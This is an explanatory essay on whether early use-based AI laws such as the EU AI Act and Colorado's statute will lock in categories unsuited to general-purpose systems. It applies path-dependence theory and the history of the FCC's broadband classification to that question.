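# Whether early rules for narrow AI will lock in categories unsuited to general systems

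## What lock-in would mean for AI rules

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set duties according to what people use a system for, such as hiring, lending or medical care. Policymakers developed much of this approach when a typical AI product did one job, but the best-known products now do many. The older categories may stay in force after they stop fitting the products because changing them has become too difficult, an outcome usually called lock-in.

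Two products show where the difficulty comes from. An employer might buy a tool that only reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and also pay for a general assistant like ChatGPT. A recruiter can paste the same applications into the assistant and get a ranking, a programmer can have it write software, and someone in accounts can ask it about chest pain.

The ranking tool's purpose, which its brochure states, determines its legal status in the European Union. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which is guidance on the EU's AI Act, gives an "automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example of a high-risk system, meaning one that must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. As the law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines, the tool would still be high-risk if a recruiter reviewed the ranking before deciding, because human involvement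 cannot change a system's purpose.

There is no such answer for the assistant. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is automatically high-risk because someone could use it for hiring. The firm replies that the user defines the purpose by choosing the specific use, and may also take on the maker's legal duties. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start with the maker. If a company presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

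The two positions can be reconciled, since a user who applies a properly limited assistant to hiring takes over the maker's duties. But the result is odd, because identical software can be high-risk or not depending on how its maker words the sales material or which office buys it.

### Narrow and general, model and system

The ranking tool is narrow AI, which its makers build and test for one task or a few related ones. The assistant is a general system, which performs many different tasks and has uses its maker cannot list in advance.

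The difference between narrow and general systems comes from how developers train them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, write that the developer of a narrow system starts with a task, expressed as a set of inputs with the correct output for each. The developer keeps some of those examples back and later checks the system's answers against them. An evaluator therefore knows what to measure and what kind of input to expect, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Developers of general systems start with something much broader, such as predicting missing words in text, and the uses come afterwards, so there is no obvious target to test against. The uses also carry different risks. Wang and colleagues point out that a children's story raises worries about age-appropriate material, a legal draft raises worries about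 confidentiality and invented citations, and computer code may contain security holes. The same software does all of these tasks and also ranks applicants, which raises the familiar worry about discrimination.

Legal texts also separate a model from a system. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product people use, which adds an interface and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines the general-purpose version of each. A general-purpose AI model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The distinction matters because the Act has different rules for each. The European Parliament's *AI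 Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, summarizes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

A start-up can use a general-purpose model to sell a product that only ranks applicants. Use-based categories can cover this product with little difficulty because it has one use, even though the model inside it is general. They are harder to apply to products that users can put to many different uses.

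Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools with little human direction, are harder still. Someone might tell an agent to "sort out the vacancy in the sales team", and whether the agent ends up ranking applicants may depend on what it finds along the way. The original text of Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "agent". The Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy", is still broad enough to include agents.

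### Rules that turn on use

A use-based rule sets duties according to what people use a system for. The largest example is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, told the trade publication CEE Legal Matters that the Act's "whole philosophy is based on use cases". The Act treats a system as high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the AI is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside body to check that product, as with medical devices. The second is when the AI is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. Duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act also has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations.

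The Act relies heavily on two legal terms. The first is intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that supplies the system under its own name) specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, lists "What is the intended purpose of the AI system?" as its second question, straight after whether the product is an AI system at all. Other definitions in the Act depend on this one. "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means certain uses outside that purpose. A provider that cannot say what its assistant is for will therefore also struggle to say how well the assistant performs or what would count as misusing it.

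The second term is "placing on the market", which means first making a product available in the EU. Most product-safety duties begin then. This timing suits products that leave the factory finished better than it suits general systems, because their makers keep updating them and their users keep finding new uses for them. *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis that the Brussels think tank Bruegel published shortly before the Act's final approval in 2024, called the Act essentially a product safety regulation. Bruegel argued that such regulation works for single-purpose products because the risks of that one purpose can be assessed.

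The United States has no single counterpart, and much of the activity is in the states. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, one of the clearest use-based rules anywhere, imposes duties when a tool materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services. It plainly covers the ranking tool. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. California has its own regulations on automated decisions, and both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

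These AI laws build on older rules. Wang and colleagues note that regulators were applying sector-specific frameworks to narrow AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. In Colorado, for example, a lender that already sends the notice federal credit law requires need not send a second one, as long as the first also meets the state's requirements.

### Three tests

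Here, a category is locked in only if it meets three tests: its poor fit is known, it persists anyway, and it persists because of costs or interests that adopting it created. People often use "lock-in" more loosely, for any rule they would like to see gone.

1. The category fits badly.
2. It persists after the bad fit is known.
3. It persists because of costs or interests that the rule created.

Every legal category has a few awkward cases, so those alone don't meet the first test. A category fits badly when, for a large and ordinary group of systems, its central question has no stable answer, or has an answer that bears little relation to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A New Mexico bill that Wang and colleagues discuss is a small example. The bill defines AI to include systems that generate content, yet it would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That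 requirement makes sense for a credit score, but a chatbot's reply has no short list of factors to disclose. Fit is also relative, because a category with real faults may still be better than any available replacement.

The second test requires a date by which the people able to change the rule knew of the problem, and a later occasion on which they could have changed it. Warnings about the AI Act had appeared by 2024, when a Bruegel analysis described the Act's mismatch with general-purpose models. It cited Kai Zenner, whom it called one of the Act's co-architects in the European Parliament, for the view that the Act's mix of product safety and fundamental rights was not adapted to AI models. The occasion came in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the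 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the definitions of intended purpose and placing on the market stayed exactly the same, and that the definition of a safety component gained a new reference to intended purpose. This is decent evidence that the categories persisted, but weaker evidence that legislators saw a bad fit and left it alone, because warnings from some experts do not show that legislators shared their view.

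The third test is about causes, and it is the hardest to meet. If companies have built their compliance files around statements of intended purpose, and testing firms earn fees by checking those files, both would lose something if the category were dropped. Neither had that stake before the rule existed. Savova could see a market emerging in which providers advertise their general systems partly by which uses they permit. Some sellers would then have a commercial reason to defend the concept. An employers' group that opposed hiring rules before any were written is different, because its interest predates the rules. If the same legislature, with the same politics, would choose the category again when starting from scratch, lock-in does not explain why the category persists.

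On this third test the evidence from AI law is bound to be thin for now. The EU's high-risk duties are a year or more away and Colorado's begin in January, so companies have paid for preparation but not yet for years of compliance. Lock-in at this stage would mostly be a forecast. (The broader idea, that earlier choices change the cost or likelihood of later ones, is called path dependence. It can operate well before anything is locked in.)

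### Other reasons a category can last

Slow technical work can delay AI rules even when nobody has a stake in the old categories. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and had published one standard by October 2026. The delay was among the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

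Slow lawmaking is a poor explanation, though, for a category that survives a quick amendment. The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025, and EUR-Lex's entry for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the date of signature as 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Colorado's formal process was faster. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the state's new act was introduced on 1 May 2026 and signed by the governor on 14 May, although CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been trying to revise the earlier law since 2024. A legislature that can move this quickly and still leaves a definition alone either wants to keep it, cannot agree on another, or faces some drawback in changing it.

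Political disagreement can keep a rule in force even if few people like it. The EU's negotiators had expected a deal on the Omnibus in late April 2026, but the legal news site Mondaq reports that it slipped because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of product-safety laws used in the first route to high-risk status. Such a stalemate is lock-in only to the extent that one side is defending something the rule gave it. That is often hard to tell from outside, because few negotiators cite their own sunk costs to explain a position.

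The remaining possibility is that lawmakers keep a use-based category because they think it works, which is a respectable view. Wang and colleagues describe the mismatch with general systems at length, but still recommend that regulation target use cases and impact, because the features all general models share, such as size and computing power, predict harm poorly.

Colorado's 2024 act set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems across a range of fields, but the state never implemented it, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. When legislators replaced the act in 2026, there was no established compliance system to protect, and they still wrote another use-based law, though a narrower one. That looks much more like a choice than like lock-in. The first act may still have influenced the second, because companies and advocates had spent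 two years arguing over its text, and the new law repealed and reenacted the same part of the state's code.

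## How early choices become costly to reverse

Colorado could replace its 2024 AI act without much disruption because nobody had yet built much on it. In the 1980s the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David began to study what happens once people build on an early choice. They wrote about technologies such as keyboards and engines, and political scientists and legal scholars later adapted their work to institutions.

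Economists had usually assumed that accidents correct themselves. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the example of oil. When the price jumps, people use less oil and look for more of it, which brings the price back down. Under increasing returns, however, an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so an accidental lead can grow.

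Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first the traffic is mixed. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because of where someone put the traffic lights, joining it becomes safer, and soon everyone drives on that side. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be the better one. Paying a few drivers to switch would not reverse the outcome.

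A bad outcome is easier to see with numbers. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, compared technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one of Arthur's examples, each new adopter gets a payoff that depends on how many people have already adopted the same technology:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
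| Technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first adopter takes A because it yields 10 and B yields 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who takes it too, and nobody has a reason to try B. After a hundred adoptions A yields 20, but B would have yielded 34 after the same number.

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, lists David's three conditions under which a choice outlasts the equipment it came with: parts that have to fit together, gains from many people using the same technique, and investments that are hard to undo. Railway track meets all three. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways near Newcastle. Many engineers would now choose a wider one. None of the early track or rolling stock is still in service, but railways replace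 track and wheels at different times, so each new part must fit the old ones. Statutes are somewhat similar, since legislatures usually amend them a piece at a time and each new piece has to work with the rest.

### The Pólya urn

The standard mathematical illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats.

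The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, which is twice the probability of three heads in a row with a fair coin.

Each new ball matters less than the one before. With three balls in the urn, two of them red, the next draw moves the red share from 67% to either 75% or 50%. With 300 balls, no single draw can move it by more than about a third of a percentage point, so the share settles at a level that depends on chance. Pemantle (2007) reports in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one.

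The chance of drawing red from the urn equals red's current share, so on average the next draw leaves that share unchanged. A lead tends to last but not to grow, and an urn can settle at 63% red as easily as at 99%. People often use the urn as a picture of one option taking over, but this is a mistake because a takeover needs stronger feedback. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which the chance of drawing a colour rises faster than its number of balls. For instance, if the chance depends on the square of the number and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, two reds in a row raise the chance of red from 1/2 to 4/5 and then 9/10. Eventually, every draw is the same colour.

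The urn is also a poor illustration of the claim that the order of events matters. Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour it holds, so a black followed by two reds leaves the same urn as two reds followed by a black. Pierson uses the urn to argue that early draws have a powerful effect, which is also true, because changing an early draw affects the outcome more than changing a late one. Forcing the first ball to be red instead of black raises the expected final share of red by 33 percentage points, while forcing the 98th raises it by one.

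Even weak support for the alternative can eventually erase an early lead. Suppose that each draw from an urn of two colours adds a thousand balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other. Pemantle's survey includes a proof that the share of each colour then always converges to one half, regardless of the early draws. With these numbers, though, getting there would take more draws than anyone could make in a lifetime. Weak but steady criticism of a legal category might similarly work too slowly to help the people living under it.

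Increasing returns do not prove that history decided the result. Around 1900, cars powered by petrol, steam and electricity all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them. Page thinks petrol would have won every time if history were rerun, because its returns grew fastest. Similarly, evidence that companies have invested in a use-based category in AI rules would show that the category has support, but not that another category could have won.

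### Where the feedback comes from

To apply this to a law, we have to identify the feedback that the extra ball represents. Pierson takes four sources of positive feedback from Arthur's work on technology and, following the economic historian Douglass North, extends them to institutions. A hypothetical agency that sorts products into legal classes could have all four.

- **Set-up costs.** The agency pays once for forms, databases and trained staff, and each later case is cheap by comparison.
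- **Learning effects.** Officials and lawyers get better at applying the classes, including to borderline products.
- **Coordination effects.** Insurers and neighbouring countries adopt the same classes, so using them becomes more convenient for everyone.
- **Adaptive expectations.** Companies expect the classes to last and design their next products to fit, which helps to make the expectation come true.

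Pierson dislikes the phrase "sunk costs" for these effects because past spending is not a reason to keep anything. The agency's database matters because it will still be useful in the future, and because a new set of classes would need a new database. Compliance files built around an AI tool's stated purpose are a current example of this.

Page takes a fuller example, American health insurance, from the work of the political scientist Jacob Hacker. President Franklin Roosevelt won a national pension scheme but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls limited pay but not benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and insurers organised themselves to sell to firms, which put individual plans at a disadvantage. A gap in a temporary wage rule helped shape a system that has lasted for generations.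 Page stresses that the popularity of employers' plans was only part of the cause, because they also crowded out alternatives.

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such feedback, for four reasons.

One reason early laws are hard to reverse is that most political action is collective. A law benefits people who did nothing to get it passed, so organising a campaign is hard, and groups that manage it tend to last. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. A group that helped to pass a law is therefore quite likely to still exist when someone proposes repealing it.

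Politics also involves many binding rules. A worker with a bad employer can look for another, but a company that dislikes a statute usually has to comply or leave the country. Once the company has adapted to the statute, it has something to lose if the statute changes.

Early choices also become harder to reverse because people who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may widen. Mistakes are harder to notice in politics than in a market, because politics has no equivalent of prices. When a policy disappoints, it is hard to tell which part failed, and people tend to notice whatever fits the view they already hold. A legal category is partly such a view, so an official who has spent years asking what each product is for will probably ask the same of the next one.

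Bad choices are generally harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to a better one, but people can't switch from a bad statute to a rival one. The people who could change the law also tend to focus on the short term. In 1981, when an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, Stockman did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Legislators also often make their laws hard to repeal on purpose, because their opponents may win the next election.

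These are reasons to expect feedback, but Pierson does not measure how often it occurs or how strong it is. Some early choices can still be reversed, because a government can order everyone to switch at once, which no market can do. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system. That change was fairly cheap, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Pierson doubts that governments will often force an expensive switch.

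### Law that depends on other law

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway identifies three kinds of path dependence in the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. The first, increasing returns, comes from precedent, since each decision makes a similar one more likely. In the second, evolutionary path dependence, the law may change in sudden bursts, but each change has to work with existing law. The third, sequencing path dependence, arises when several people choose among competing options one step at a time, so the order of the steps can decide the result.

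The order in which a committee votes on options can determine which one it chooses. Suppose one of three members prefers option X to Y and Y to Z, another prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and the last prefers Z to X and X to Y. If they vote on X against Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y against Z, Y wins and then loses to X. The final choice changes from Z to X even though nobody has changed their mind or spent any money. A legal category could result from the order of votes in the same way, but it would still fail the third test for lock-in if no costs or interests of its own kept it in place.

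Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. This conclusion applies only partly to AI legislation. A legislature does not have to follow its own earlier statutes, but courts will gradually set precedents on what the terms in those statutes mean.

How hard a legal concept is to remove depends largely on what else relies on it. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls a legal approach "embedded" to the extent that other parts of the law depend on it, especially when the organisation of the legal system also supports it. Intended purpose is well embedded in the EU AI Act because several of the Act's other definitions rely on it. Replacing it would mean rewriting those definitions and whatever relies on them. Removing one entry from the list of sensitive uses would require much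 less rewriting. Bell's idea is useful because cross-references can be counted before anybody knows what compliance will cost.

### The objection from economics

The best-known critics of all this are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who think that harmful lock-in is rare in markets and perhaps non-existent. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, separate three claims that they say other writers run together:

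- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice persists and does no harm. A child parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, and it is now costly to change.
- **Third-degree:** people had a better option that they could have recognised and achieved, and they did not take it.

Everyone accepts that early choices often persist without doing harm, and that honest mistakes are common. Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable errors as inefficient, and they say nobody has documented a convincing case of one in private markets.

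They reply to Arthur's table that someone would notice the difference between 20 and 34. If a company owned technology B, it could sell B cheaply to the first users and recover the money later. If no one owned B, the adopters could agree to choose it. Even without an agreement, people might choose B if they expected a hundred others to follow.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, QWERTY won because early touch-typing schools happened to teach it. Offices then bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. The rival Dvorak keyboard, from the 1930s, was supposedly so much better that a typist would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to August Dvorak, who had supervised the US Navy study that people cited as proof. Puffert,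 who is sympathetic to David, concedes that retraining would not pay, but still thinks that typists have a somewhat worse keyboard for historical reasons. He cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis prefer studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

Defenders of path dependence mostly answer that inefficiency was never the main point. Puffert notes that people in the standard cases could not foresee the consequences, so it is no surprise that they did not avoid them. Pierson adds that whether an error was avoidable matters a good deal to a policymaker but much less to someone explaining why an institution exists.

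The more important reply for AI rules is that laws have no owners, so nobody can patent a better definition of a high-risk system, offer it to early adopters at a loss and profit from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis largely accept this. They write that the entrepreneur has no complete counterpart in lawmaking, and that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding path dependence where law develops out of earlier law. They do cite one study that points the other way. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein found that American states' statutes on limited liability companies tended strongly towards uniformity, but that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is encouraging, although fifty states that can watch and copy one another are unusually well placed to correct an early mistake.

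Regulation can keep an outdated practice in place, as it did with Britain's coal wagons. British railways hauled coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked them as early as 1915. Scott, a historian whose research Puffert summarises, estimates that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a sensible way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from those. One obstacle to change was that the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. Another was a set of nineteenth-century rules that had protected collieries and other wagon owners from unfair treatment by the railways. Decades later, the same rules obliged the railways either to carry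 the antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

This looks like lock-in by the three tests, since the wagons fitted badly, observers knew it, and rights created by the old rules stood in the way of reform. It may not be third-degree path dependence, though. Puffert points out that Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules, so nobody can say whether earlier reform would have been worth it. More generally, a category can be locked in even if keeping it is now the cheapest option.

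### Change without repeal

Pierson's article describes brief formative moments followed by long periods of stability. Other political scientists, including Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and Hacker, thought this account left out too much, because institutions that look stable often change gradually. They distinguish four ways this happens.

Drift happens when a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes as the world changes. A minimum wage that legislators never adjust for inflation is worth less every year. Hacker used the idea to explain how American social programmes came to protect people less well even though Congress had repealed few of them. Drift can be deliberate, since people who like the new effect only have to block updates to the rule.

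Layering adds new rules while the old ones stay in force. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which left the use-based rules in place, is a close example. In conversion, officials or courts reinterpret an old rule to serve a new purpose, as American regulators did when they applied a distinction from 1980 to broadband. Displacement replaces one rule with another, as happened in Colorado in 2026.

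Mahoney and Thelen also proposed a way of predicting which form to expect. It depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block its repeal, and on how much freedom officials have in interpreting it:

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block repeal** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block repeal** | Displacement | Conversion |

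In real cases, several of the forms in the table can occur together. This makes lock-in harder to establish, because an unchanged definition is weak evidence of lock-in if officials now apply it differently. In its draft guidelines, for example, the Commission interprets "intended purpose" broadly for general assistants. If courts accept this interpretation, an old term will cover products that it did not obviously fit.

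Changing rules gradually can also make them harder to replace later. New rules added to old ones usually refer to the old concepts, which makes those concepts more embedded in Bell's sense. Skilful reinterpretation resolves the most urgent complaints, which removes much of the pressure for reform.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these costs might add up. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of euros.

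Replacing a badly fitting category costs more the longer it has been in force, because people keep building on it. Suppose the cost of replacement starts at 10 and rises by 8 each year, while the misfit costs society 5 a year. If reformers count the benefits over the ten years after replacement, reform is worth 50, so it pays only before year 5. If the misfit costs 10 a year, reform is worth 100 and pays until shortly after year 11.

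| Years in force | Cost of switching | Benefit if misfit costs 5 a year | Benefit if misfit costs 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 34 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 74 | 50 | 100 |
| 11 | 98 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 106 | 50 | 100 |

With the lower misfit, a legislature that does nothing in year 3 gives up a net gain of 16. By year 8, acting would bring a net loss of 24. Liebowitz and Margolis would consider the error avoidable if someone could have recognised the problem in year 3, even though correcting it is no longer worthwhile.

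The result depends on how far ahead people look. A politician who counts only the next four years sees a benefit of 20 instead of 50, so for them reform stops being worthwhile after about fifteen months. The result also depends on the switching cost rising by the same amount every year. If it levelled off at 40, say because companies had finished adapting, reform would always be worthwhile for someone who counts the full benefit of 50.

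The assumption that the misfit stays constant is probably the least realistic one for AI, since general systems keep taking on new uses. Suppose instead that the misfit's annual cost starts at 5 and grows by 0.8 a year, and that reformers count the benefit of reform as ten years of savings at the current annual cost. That benefit then rises by 8 a year, as fast as the cost of switching. With that growth or anything faster, the benefit to society as a whole always exceeds the cost of switching. Reform may still not happen, because the companies and officials who would bear that cost may not be the ones who would gain.

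## How a line drawn in 1980 came to govern broadband

In the United States, the rules for home internet connections depend on a distinction that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, drew in 1980. Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1996, when most home users reached the internet through a phone call. The FCC has since changed its mind several times about which side of the distinction broadband falls on. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the question in *In re MCP No. 185*, partly by looking at what the FCC had meant in 1980.

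This history is a better test of lock-in than any AI law so far, because companies and officials have had decades to build on the 1980 categories.

### Computers on the telephone network

People had to travel to early computers to use them. In the 1960s they began to reach computers over telephone lines, which led to a data services industry. Stockbrokers could look up prices from their offices, and hotels and airlines could process reservations.

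*The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (Blevins, 2016) describes the difficulty this created for the FCC. The new data companies depended on phone lines, but the phone companies wanted to sell data services too, which gave them a reason to treat these customers badly. The FCC had long regulated phone companies as common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone on fair terms, but nobody had regulated data services. Neither common-carrier rules nor a lack of regulation seemed to suit a business that sold both phone and data services.

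The FCC opened the first of its Computer Inquiries in 1966. According to *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), a staff paper by an FCC lawyer, the agency mainly asked whether data-processing companies should be common carriers, and whether phone companies that sold data processing should face rules against favoring their own service over a rival's. In 1971 the FCC decided that data-processing companies should not be common carriers, because it found plenty of suppliers and no natural barrier to new ones.

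The second inquiry ended in 1980 by drawing a line between "basic" and "enhanced" services. A basic service offered "a pure transmission capability over a communications path that is virtually transparent", so the customer's information came out as it went in. An enhanced service used computer processing to alter the customer's information, supplied different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. A phone call was basic, and a database that people consulted over the phone line was enhanced.

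Jordan (2024) explains in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Former FCC Chief Technologist Scott Jordan* that the FCC hoped this split would leave computer services unregulated while giving every company that sold them access to phone lines on equal terms. A phone company that sold an enhanced service therefore had to offer the underlying line to its competitors on the terms it gave itself. Blevins compares this to protecting new cars by regulating only the roads.

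### From the FCC's rules into a statute

A 1982 court decree that restricted what the regional phone companies could sell used a reworded version of the FCC's distinction. Congress adapted the decree's wording in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Basic service became "telecommunications service", and enhanced service became "information service".

Under Title II of the Act, a company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier. It must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into a fund that subsidises service in places such as rural areas. A company that provides an information service has few duties, and the FCC may not treat it as a common carrier.

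Congress was mainly thinking about telephones. In the late 1990s, more than 90% of households that used the internet connected by dial-up. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), a memo by the committee's majority staff, acknowledges that Congress did not contemplate broadband when it passed the Act.

### Home broadband under each definition

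Suppose someone at home types in the name of a streaming site to watch a film. Their computer sends a request over the broadband company's network, and the site sends the film back.

The Act defines telecommunications as carrying "information of the user's choosing" between "points specified by the user" and delivering it unaltered. A company that offers this to the public for a fee is providing a telecommunications service. On this reading, broadband qualifies because the viewer picks the site and the film, the film arrives as the site sent it, and the broadband company charges a monthly fee.

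An information service is the "offering of a capability for" doing any of eight things with information "via telecommunications", including storing and retrieving it. Broadband lets a viewer retrieve a film from someone else's computer, so on this reading it is an information service.

One objection to the first reading is that a broadband company does more than carry data. It looks up the numerical address that belongs to a site's name, and it may keep copies of popular material closer to its customers. Both tasks involve processing or storing information. Jordan replies that they fall under an exception in the Act, under which processing done to manage a telecommunications network does not count as an information service.

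Anyone who adopts the second reading has to explain why a telephone line is not an information service as well, since a caller can ring the bank and retrieve a balance. The Sixth Circuit answered that "information" here means something like data on a computer, and that a phone company merely transmits what a speaker creates. Voicemail and call menus might be information services, but the judges regarded them as extras that don't change the phone service's status. Free Press (2025), an advocacy group that had defended the FCC's rules in the case, objected that phone calls now travel as binary code too, and that much internet traffic is live human speech. The objection is fair, because a video call over broadband is closer to a phone call than to a website, and the same connection carries all three.

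Jordan offers a comparison from when Netflix mailed DVDs. Netflix provided the films and the Postal Service carried them, and nobody would have said the Postal Service offered films. The Sixth Circuit thought such arguments overlooked the word "capability". In its view, a company does not have to store or fetch the film itself, as long as it gives customers the means to get it.

Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "via telecommunications". Every information service involves some transmission, so a company that supplies both the wire and access to the internet could fit either definition. The classification depends on whether the company is offering transmission to its customers or just using it to deliver something else. Similarly, an airline that includes a free checked bag could be said to offer baggage transport or simply a flight.

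### Moving broadband between the boxes

The question hardly came up with dial-up, because customers usually paid a phone company for the line and another company, such as AOL, for internet access. The access came with email and a home page showing the weather and stock prices. In 1998 the FCC reported to Congress that internet access of this kind was an information service. The same year it decided that DSL, a faster way of sending data over phone lines, was a telecommunications service when a phone company sold it as transmission alone. No one who commented on that decision disagreed.

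Cable companies then began to sell internet access over wires they owned. In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable internet access was a single, integrated information service. Commissioner Michael Copps objected that the agency was "playing a game of regulatory musical chairs", in a dissent quoted on the Benton Institute's *Information Service or Telecommunications Service?* page.

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2005 in *Brand X*. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, after a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The justices found the word "offering" ambiguous and the FCC's reading of it reasonable, so they accepted that reading without deciding which one was best. The FCC soon put internet access over phone lines, power lines and mobile networks in the same category.

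The politics changed with net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow down particular websites. In 2010 the FCC tried to impose net neutrality rules while leaving broadband in the more lightly regulated category. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 2014 that the agency could impose such rules only on common carriers. After that, the FCC had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service to impose net neutrality rules without help from Congress.

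The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, under President Obama. It reversed that decision in 2017, under President Trump, and restored it in 2024, under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and 2017 orders, although they reached opposite conclusions, because *Chevron* required only that each reading of the statute be permissible.

| Year | Service | FCC's classification | Result in court |
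|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Dial-up internet access | Information | |
| 1998 | DSL sold as transmission alone | Telecommunications | |
| 2002 | Cable internet | Information | Upheld in 2005 |
| 2005–2007 | Internet access over phone lines, power lines and mobile networks | Information | |
| 2015 | Broadband | Telecommunications | Upheld in 2016 |
| 2017 | Broadband | Information | Upheld in 2019 |
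| 2024 | Broadband | Telecommunications | Struck down in 2025 |

Throughout all this there were still two boxes, one with heavy duties and one with few, and the definitions of both stayed as Congress had written them in 1996. Only broadband's place changed. (The heavy box was also lighter than it sounds, because the FCC waived most of its duties for broadband through a power called forbearance.)

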